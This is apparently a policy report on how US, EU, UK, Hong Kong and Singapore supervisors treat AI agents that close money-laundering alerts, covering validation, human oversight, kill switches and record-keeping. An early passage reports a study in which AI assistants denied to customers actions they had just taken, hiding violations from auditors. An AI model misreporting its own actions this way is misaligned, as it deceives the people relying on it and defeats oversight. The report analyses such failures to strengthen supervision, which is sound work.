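Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Monitoring rare events suits alert closure because an agent with high average accuracy may still close a large share of the few reportable cases.

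Testing the model alone can also mislead. A deployed agent combines a language model with a "harness", the software that controls what the model sees and which tools it may use. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four models in five harnesses on 156 cases in a simulated bank, with rules adapted from EU law, including a ban on telling a customer about a money laundering report. One model handled 93.6 percent of cases correctly and ranked first when a second copy of it reviewed each action. When it had to search for the bank's policy, it fell to 82.1 percent and ranked last.

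The averages for the harnesses were close, ranging from 87.3 to 92.1 percent, and the evidence that the effect varies by model was suggestive but not conclusive. The models were of moderate size and ran with their reasoning turned off, so the best current systems would probably do better. Even so, a bank should validate the agent it will actually run, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the harness or the model.

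Huyut also compared what the assistants did with what they told customers. In 26 percent of the violations, the assistant denied an action it had just taken. An auditor who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The equivalent in alert review is a note that lists all nine of Northfield's recipients as checked when the log shows five searches. Auditors should compare a sample of notes with the logs.

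The assistants also often failed rules that required counting days, regardless of the harness, and adding a reviewer did not help with the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan. So ordinary software should calculate the 30-day SAR filing deadline.

The OCC's documentation provisions include keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions, according to the National Law Review. On audit, Greenberg Traurig reports that systems that have serious consequences, change rapidly or are highly autonomous may warrant more frequent or more substantive independent challenge. Such challenge should prevent arrangements like U.S. Bank's, where one employee both validated the monitoring software and largely ran it.

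### What examiners have been asking

Examiners were asking about AI well before the framework appeared. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report from June 2026, cites three unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, including know-your-customer checks and sanctions screening.

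The questions covered:

- what data a system can reach, and whether it can infer data it was not meant to have
- how people oversee it, and who has the authority to intervene
- whether the bank has a "kill switch" to shut it down
- whether vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's own standards
- how the bank would leave a vendor after a security failure

One source said that AI came up in every bank examination. The regulators were gathering information and had not yet told banks what to do.

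By October, control of autonomous systems had become a larger concern. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three US regulators were asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, whether they used Chinese-developed technology, and whether they used AI agents in cyber defense. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but the questions about intervention and shutdown match themes in the framework the OCC published a few weeks later.

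Many banks would struggle to answer the question about shutdown. American Banker reported that 72 percent of banks lack AI kill switches and failure reporting. Even if a vendor promises that an agent "can be disabled at any time", the bank still needs to know who gives the order, how long shutdown takes and what happens to the alerts afterwards.

### FinCEN's proposed program rule

Examiners ask about the AI system and also judge the whole compliance program, and FinCEN wants to change how they judge programs. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a rule, proposed on April 7, that would put effectiveness ahead of "mere technical compliance". The proposal replaces the one from 2024 and would let senior management approve the program instead of requiring board approval.

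The proposal distinguishes establishing a program (designing it) from maintaining it (carrying out the design in all material respects). If a bank has established its program properly, FinCEN would generally take enforcement action only over a significant or systemic failure to maintain it. Banking supervisors would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before a significant action, except in urgent cases.

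The distinction could be awkward to apply to AI. Suppose a bank approves an agent to close low-risk alerts, and a software update makes it close high-risk ones too. That looks like a failure to maintain the program, and the bank might avoid action if it noticed quickly. But if the bank set the agent's threshold to match its staff numbers, as U.S. Bank did with its alert caps, the fault is in the program's design, and the proposed protection may not apply.

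When deciding whether to act against a bank, FinCEN's director would consider whether it uses "innovative tools such as artificial intelligence that demonstrate the effectiveness" of its program. To satisfy that wording, the bank would have to show that its AI system helps it find crime, not just that it bought one. It could do so by reporting the share of known cases the system detects, for example.

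The proposal would also restrain auditors and examiners. Independent tests should use objective criteria, and auditors should not substitute their own judgment for the bank's. An auditor could still report that the agent closed 15 of 300 known reportable cases. It is less clear whether the auditor could call 15 too many if the bank had documented why it accepted that number. FinCEN shares the industry's concerns about applying model risk principles to anti-money laundering programs and asked for comments on the issue.

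The comment period ended on June 9. The Federal Reserve issued its own version in July, and FinCEN expects the banking agencies' rules to match its own in substance. FinCEN does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the existing program rules still apply and a bank cannot yet count on the promised credit for using AI.

### Money services businesses

The OCC's framework does not apply to Northfield's money transmitter. The IRS examines MSBs for FinCEN, using a manual that FinCEN published in 2008, long before firms used language models to review alerts. The examination is similar to a bank's and covers the risk assessment, the written program, the independent review and a sample of transactions.

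State regulators license and examine money transmitters, sometimes jointly when a firm operates across the country. Steptoe reports that in September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published a risk-based framework for state examiners to assess financial institutions' use of AI. For a transmitter, the framework is probably a better guide to the next examination than the OCC's document.

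New York goes further, with binding rules known as Part 504. They apply to state-chartered banks, New York branches of foreign banks, and money transmitters and check cashers licensed in the state. By April 15 each year, the board or a senior officer must certify that the firm's transaction monitoring and sanctions filtering comply. The firm must test both systems end to end, including the data that enters them. It must also document its detection scenarios and thresholds, and control changes to them.

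Under one provision, the firm's written protocols must identify the individuals responsible for deciding which alerts lead to a filing or other action. Those individuals do not have to read every alert, but a transmitter cannot satisfy the provision by naming software, such as an AI agent.

Too little automation can also put a certification at risk. In 2022, New York's regulator fined Robinhood Crypto $30 million, partly because it had certified compliance improperly. The firm had been slow to replace a manual monitoring system that was inadequate for its size and transaction volume.

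The transmitter's own bank may ask the most demanding questions. In 2005, FinCEN and the banking agencies issued guidance setting out basic checks for banks to make on MSB customers, such as confirming registration and state licenses. For riskier MSBs, a bank may also review the compliance program and the results of independent tests. The agencies have said they do not expect banks to act as the industry's regulators. But a transmitter cannot operate without a bank account, so it has little choice but to answer when its bank asks how its AI agent works. Mayer Brown expects banks to pass their oversight expectations on to partners in payments programs.

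FinCEN's proposed program rule would apply to money services businesses as well as banks, but the fact sheet describes the limits on enforcement and the credit for using AI only for banks. A money transmitter that adopts AI in the hope of lenient treatment may not get it.

### A file for an agent that closes alerts

Suppose a national bank has bought the agent from the earlier example. The agent receives 10,000 alerts a month and closes 6,740 of them without human review. The bank keeps a file for its examiner. The results in the table are invented.

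In the last column, "guidance" includes the OCC's framework, which guides examiners but does not bind the bank. "Good practice" means that no federal rule or guidance specifically calls for the item.

| Item | What the bank could show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Closes alerts on low- and medium-risk customers with fewer than ten counterparties; cannot change ratings or file SARs | Guidance |
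| Validation | Closed 15 of 300 old alerts that had led to SARs | Guidance |
| Change log | New model version on October 12, after a repeat of the 300-alert test | Guidance |
| Case record | Evidence retrieved, explanation accepted, model version and outcome | Law for documents supporting a SAR; guidance for the rest |
| Sampling results | 4 wrong closures among 300 from the riskiest tenth; none among 300 of the others | Good practice |
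| Reviewer test results | Quality reviewers caught 41 of 50 planted wrong closures | Good practice |
| Overrides | Supervisors reopened 31 closures and recorded why | Guidance |
| Shutdown test | Agent stopped four minutes after the order; staff reopened the three alerts it closed in that time | Guidance |
| Vendor terms | 30 days' notice of changes, access to logs, no training on the bank's data | Guidance; SAR secrecy is law |
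| Independent test | Auditors outside the compliance team checked the program, including the agent | Law |

A New York-licensed transmitter would have to mark more of the table as law, because Part 504 requires testing, change control and documented thresholds.

Banks are most likely to mistake habit for a legal requirement when keeping case records. The agencies' October 2025 answers do not require a bank to document a decision not to file a SAR, but if the bank later discovers a fault, a record lets it find every alert affected. Phelps Dunbar's *Agentic AI* (2025) advises community banks to use audit logs that nobody can alter and to have a person sign off on every SAR. This advice is still sensible, although the 2011 model guidance in force when it was written no longer applies.

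The bank should not tell the examiner that the agent made four mistakes, because the sample results and the reviewers' detection rate together suggest that it made more. Reviewers found four errors in a sample of 300 from the riskiest 674 closures, which suggests about nine in that whole group. Because they catch only 82 percent of planted errors, eleven is a better estimate. They found none in a sample of 300 from the other 6,066 closures, but that group could still contain about 60 errors, or more if the reviewers missed some.

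The validation gives a second estimate of wrong closures. The agent closed 15 of 300 known cases, a miss rate of 5 percent, though with a test of this size the true rate could be from about 3 to 8 percent. If 400 alerts a month are reportable, the agent wrongly closes between 12 and 32 of them, which fits the sampling results. If the sample had pointed to 100 wrong closures, the old test cases would no longer resemble current crime, and the bank would need new ones.

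The shutdown test is incomplete unless it covers staffing. With the agent running, nine analysts can handle the 163 or so alerts it escalates each day. With the agent off, 500 alerts a day need human review, and nine analysts can review only about 162. The backlog would grow by roughly 340 a day and reach about 3,400 after two working weeks. A manager who knows this will hesitate to turn the agent off. The bank should arrange in advance to bring in extra reviewers or switch to an older version of the agent that it has already tested, and include the plan in the file.

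Vendor terms deserve a careful reading because the vendor may rely on another company's model. Greenberg Traurig notes that a bank can depend on such a "fourth party" without having a contract with it or being able to see its work, and that the bank still remains accountable. A vendor that promises 30 days' notice of model changes can't give it if it learns of a change only on the day it happens. The contract could require the vendor to keep using a fixed model version until the bank has tested the next one.

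### Does lighter supervision weaken these checks?

The OCC and FDIC have narrowed the grounds on which examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice that a bank must correct a problem. According to Crowell & Moring, standards in force since November 2, 2026 require an actual violation of banking or related law, or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. A possible future violation or a departure from the OCC's AI framework is not enough.

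Since January 2026, OCC examiners at community banks no longer have to do recurring reviews that only agency policy required, and they are to focus on material financial risks, according to Mondaq's *OCC Announces Guidance Reducing Compliance Scope For Community Banks*. They must still do the BSA review because a statute requires it. The OCC may take action against a large bank over practices it would tolerate in a small one (Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*).

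The regulators argue that examiners and banks were spending too much time on paperwork that caught no criminals. The argument has some merit, because a bank could satisfy a checklist with a validation report, a policy and a reviewer's signature on every closure, and still not know how many reportable cases its AI agent missed. An examiner who asked only about effectiveness would discover this sooner. Lighter regulation may also encourage banks to replace weak fixed rules with better models, as OCBC did in Singapore.

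Missed cases stay hidden unless somebody looks for them. U.S. Bank tested transactions below its alert limits and found many that should have been reported. Those results would have been strong evidence of a violation under any standard, but the bank stopped testing. If a bank today never tests its AI agent on known cases, an examiner may find the practice worrying but have no violation to cite. The examiner may also find it hard to show that missed reports pose a material financial risk before the bank faces a large penalty. The new standard therefore favors a bank that does not measure its errors over one that does, at least until something goes wrong.

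The underlying duties have not become lighter. Banks must still report suspicious activity, and FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services in August 2026, in the middle of these reforms. Federal law still requires the banking agencies to issue a cease-and-desist order against a bank that fails to establish and maintain the required BSA procedures. So lighter supervision mainly weakens early warning of problems, especially at banks that collect little evidence about their own systems.

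Examiners could recover much of that early warning with one routine request for the agent's results on alerts that had previously led to SARs. This test requires no new rule, and its results would be direct evidence of the effectiveness FinCEN wants to reward. If a bank could not produce them, the examiner would have reason to investigate that gap next.

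## What supervisors in Europe and Asia ask for

Like American examiners, supervisors in Europe and Asia do not appear to set a minimum share of errors that the people overseeing AI must catch. Countries differ in what they ask firms to show about those people and in how binding the requests are. A firm that breaks a law can face a penalty, while guidance describes what a supervisor will look for, and industry principles are standards that banks write for themselves.

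### Is a money laundering system high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, most of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes AI that judges whether individuals are creditworthy, except AI used to detect financial fraud. It does not include transaction monitoring, customer risk ratings or sanctions screening.

An AI agent that closes alerts is probably not high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The nearest high-risk category is law enforcement, which covers systems used by or on behalf of the police and similar authorities. A bank looking for money launderers is carrying out its own legal duty, so the argument that it works on behalf of the police is weak. The Act's preamble also excludes financial intelligence units, the public bodies that receive suspicion reports, from this category when they analyze information under anti-money laundering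 law. It would be odd to treat banks more strictly than the units they report to.

A system that rates customers for money laundering risk may become high-risk under the EU AI Act if the bank also uses the rating to judge whether a customer will repay a loan. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats finance agents as high-risk when they assess creditworthiness. The paper points out that the Act does not define "agent", so an agent's legal status depends on what it does and whom it affects.

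### What Article 14 would require

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

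Article 26 also requires the firm that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A reviewer who has 72 seconds per note might have the training and the authority, but hardly the support. But the Act sets no maximum workload and does not explicitly require firms to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. The requirement on automation bias is the least convincing, because training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from wrong advice.

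Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. According to Nannini and colleagues, the standard on human oversight was still a working draft in early 2026, due for completion in the last quarter of the year. The EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently comply with the Act. A bank could have this problem if its supplier updates a model without notice.

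The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments expand the AI Office's role in enforcement.

For most compliance departments, the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation matters more than the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and it applies almost five months earlier, from July 10, 2027. Its Article 76(5) requires human intervention in certain decisions about customers, whether or not the system is high-risk under the AI Act.

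### The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority

AMLA will directly supervise about 40 financial groups from 2028 and is writing the detailed rules for everyone else. It has drafted standards on customer due diligence but does not appear to have issued one on the people who oversee AI.

Older guidance addresses human oversight more directly. In 2022, the European Banking Authority told firms that onboard customers remotely to state in their procedures which steps are fully automatic and which need a person. The guideline is easy to satisfy on paper, because a firm can list a human step without showing that the person does anything useful.

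The same authority found in July 2025 that more than half of the serious compliance failures in its database involved improper use of compliance technology. This suggests that European supervisors have reason to ask who understands the tool a bank has bought. It doesn't show that the technology does more harm than good, because the database contains only failures.

Article 77 of the regulation requires a firm to keep a record of its assessment of possibly suspicious activity, including the information it considered and the result, even if it decides not to report. American firms have no such duty. A bank that brings an American AI agent to Europe and leaves its record-keeping switched off would break the law there.

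### Britain relies on named managers

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has no separate rulebook for AI. In September 2025, it said it did not plan to add one and would rely on its existing rules, including those on senior managers. Its guide to financial crime controls, last revised substantially in November 2024, gives examples of good and poor practice in transaction monitoring but is not binding.

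The rules on senior managers are law. A bank must give a named person responsibility for its financial crime controls, and its money laundering reporting officer is also a senior manager. If the bank breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the FCA can penalize that manager personally, but it must prove that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

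It is still unclear what counts as a reasonable step for a manager whose staff have handed alerts to software. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. A 2016 case gives some indication. The FCA fined Steven Smith, the former reporting officer of Sonali Bank's British arm, £17,900. He had assured the board that controls were working even though internal auditors had warned of weaknesses. A manager who tells the board that "people review the AI's work" without having seen any test results runs a similar risk.

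The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks' financial soundness, also issued a statement on model risk in 2023 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. It expects these banks to make a senior manager responsible for their model risk framework and to validate models independently. The statement covers AI models, whereas the American model guidance of April 2026 leaves out generative and agentic AI.

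None of this replaces the duty of the nominated officer, who can go to prison for failing to report. The senior manager rules do not cover payment institutions, so the London equivalent of Northfield's money transmitter would be exempt from them but would still have to appoint a nominated officer.

### Hong Kong asked banks to explain their plans

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has pushed banks toward AI more directly than the other supervisors. Its circular of September 9, 2024, *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring of Suspicious Activities*, told banks with significant operations in Hong Kong to study whether they could use AI to monitor transactions, then write an implementation plan based on the results. It set a deadline of the end of March 2025 and said boards should sign off on both documents.

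The HKMA annex *What are the benefits of artificial intelligence in monitoring suspicious activities?* (2024) comes close to endorsing automated first-line review. One benefit it lists is that the system's preliminary assessments replace the initial ones staff used to make by hand, provided the bank tests and retrains the model adequately. A single investigator can then review everything about a customer together. The annex also calls for the right balance between technology and human expertise, but does not specify which alerts, if any, software may close by itself.

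By November 2025, more than 30 percent of institutions had adopted AI for this work, and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) expected the share to exceed 80 percent within 24 months, according to Timothy Loh LLP's *HKMA Supporting Artificial Intelligence Adoption in AML/CFT* (2025). A month later, HKMA (2025) reported from a review of banks' controls that every monitoring system it examined could detect unusual transactions, but that banks had closed certain alerts "without sufficient justification and analysis". An AI agent could easily do the same, since the models in Bretton AI's benchmark often kept inadequate records even when they decided correctly.

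A bank can also break the law in Hong Kong by keeping poor records. The Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorist Financing Ordinance requires banks to examine the background of complex or unusual transactions that have no apparent economic or lawful purpose, and to set out their findings in writing. This requirement would probably cover Northfield's payments to nine strangers.

HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (June 2026) requires banks to be able to explain how their models work, how they validate the results, and how they manage bias, drift and over-reliance. Responsibility stays with the board and senior management. HKMA's position comes closest of those compared here to asking for evidence about the reviewers, because a bank cannot explain how it manages over-reliance unless it knows how often staff accept wrong output. The report also urges boards to seek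 better detection as well as faster work. It notes that more than half of financial institutions report using AI in risk functions, while fewer than a third have fully integrated model governance.

One of the report's four case studies concerns a digital bank's "face watch list". A bank in the EU would need legal advice about such a list. The AI Act exempts software that only confirms a person is who they claim to be, but not software that identifies people remotely by comparing them with a database. The definition of remote identification depends partly on whether people take an active part, and an applicant who takes a selfie arguably does. If the system counted as remote identification, two qualified people would have to confirm each match before the bank acted on it.

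The HKMA's covering circular, *Supporting Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), tells banks to keep their plans under review and report progress when asked. It also announces a workshop on AI agents for the next day, so more specific expectations may follow.

### Singapore's guidelines of October 2026

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines on AI risk on October 7, 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that they apply to all forms of AI and all financial institutions, so they cover money transmitters as well as banks. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that they cover AI agents.

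The expectations take effect in two phases. From October 7, 2027, a firm needs board oversight, risk assessments and an inventory of its AI systems. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, the inventory should name the people accountable for each system, and the risk assessment should consider how much autonomy the system has. Testing, monitoring and human control follow in October 2028. Between the two dates, a firm could meet the guidelines by naming the person responsible for an AI agent that closes alerts, without showing that this person can control it. Singapore's existing rules on money laundering apply throughout.

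Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* reports that, under the draft of November 2025, overseers should have the necessary capabilities and authority, and firms should design systems to make oversight easier. Sanganeria (2026), in *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*, adds that the draft asked firms to allow for automation bias and decision fatigue and to document interventions. Including fatigue is useful because Article 14 of the AI Act mentions only automation bias.

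MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance on AI agents. Until then, firms can use several documents written with or by the industry. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes two from March 2026, a toolkit released by MAS and a handbook on generative AI from the local banking association. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* describes a third, which proposes how a firm should authorize an agent's actions, when human oversight should begin, and what to record at each decision. Firms are not required to follow these documents.

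### International standards and bankers' principles

Hong Kong's requirement for written findings and the EU's similar one both reflect standards from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). FATF sets the international standards on money laundering, and governments turn them into national law. Its Recommendation 11 calls for firms to keep the results of any analysis they do, such as inquiries into unusual transactions. FATF does not require a person to do the analysis. It has encouraged new technology, and in a 2021 report it said human judgment was still needed alongside such technology.

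The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, published principles for AI in financial crime compliance in 2022. Its members accept responsibility for decisions that rely on AI, whether they built the system or bought it. The principles include staff training and processes for challenging the technical teams, but not human approval of each output, which would be difficult for banks with millions of alerts. No supervisor enforces the principles, so they are most useful to a compliance officer who needs to persuade colleagues.

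### The positions compared

| Where | What a firm should be able to show about people | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Anti-Money Laundering Regulation | Meaningful human intervention in decisions on customers and due diligence | Law from July 10, 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Competent overseers who can override and stop the system | Law from December 2, 2027, for high-risk systems only |
| UK | A nominated officer who considers internal reports; at banks, senior managers who took reasonable steps | Law |
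| Hong Kong | How the board and management deal with over-reliance on AI | Guidance |
| Singapore | Named accountable people, then human control | Guidance, from October 2027 and October 2028 |
| United States, national banks | Reviewers with the expertise, information, capacity and authority to intervene | Guidance for examiners |
| Wolfsberg Group | Trained staff and processes to challenge technical teams | Industry principle |

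### One agent in Frankfurt, London and Hong Kong

Suppose the American bank wants to use its alert-closing agent in three more cities from late 2027. One alert concerns a tile importer that has paid six new recipients abroad. The agent accepts the explanation that they are temporary workers and closes the alert.

In Frankfurt, the agent is probably allowed to close the alert without a person, because Article 76(5) does not cover closing alerts. The bank must keep a record of the assessment. It also has to check whether its rating software treats closed alerts as a good sign and moves the importer to lighter due diligence. If so, the agent has helped change the level of due diligence without anyone intervening, and the bank should either stop the software from using closed alerts this way or have a person approve the change.

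The agent could stay much the same in London, but the reporting around it would have to change. A closed alert never reaches the nominated officer, who therefore cannot judge it. The senior manager responsible for financial crime controls should see how many known cases the agent misses, decide whether that is acceptable, and have the power to suspend the agent. The manager should ask for a test on British cases instead of relying on the American result.

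In Hong Kong, if the bank closes an unusual alert with the explanation "temporary workers" but the importer's file contains no evidence of any workers, it has reached a conclusion without sufficient analysis. The agent should escalate whenever it cannot cite a document that supports the innocent explanation. It would then close fewer alerts than in New York, and the bank would need more analysts.

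The rules in all three cities also differ from New York's once somebody suspects the importer. An American bank can generally let further payments go through after filing a report. In Britain, staff who suspect that money is criminal can commit an offense by moving it without the authorities' consent, though small payments are exempt. Hong Kong has a similar consent system. The EU regulation will require a firm to hold a suspicious transaction until the firm has reported it and followed any instructions it receives. If none arrive within three working days, the firm may generally proceed.

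If the agent froze payments whenever it escalated an alert, and performed as it does in the American example, about 88 percent of the freezes would affect customers the bank has no reason to report. The bank would do better to put alerts with pending payments at the front of the queue, so that an investigator can decide the same day.

Software updates would be harder to manage than any of these changes. The EU's outsourcing limits require the Frankfurt business to approve new detection criteria itself. If New York installs an update before Frankfurt has approved it, the bank will be running two versions of the agent, and test results for one will be weak evidence of how the other performs.
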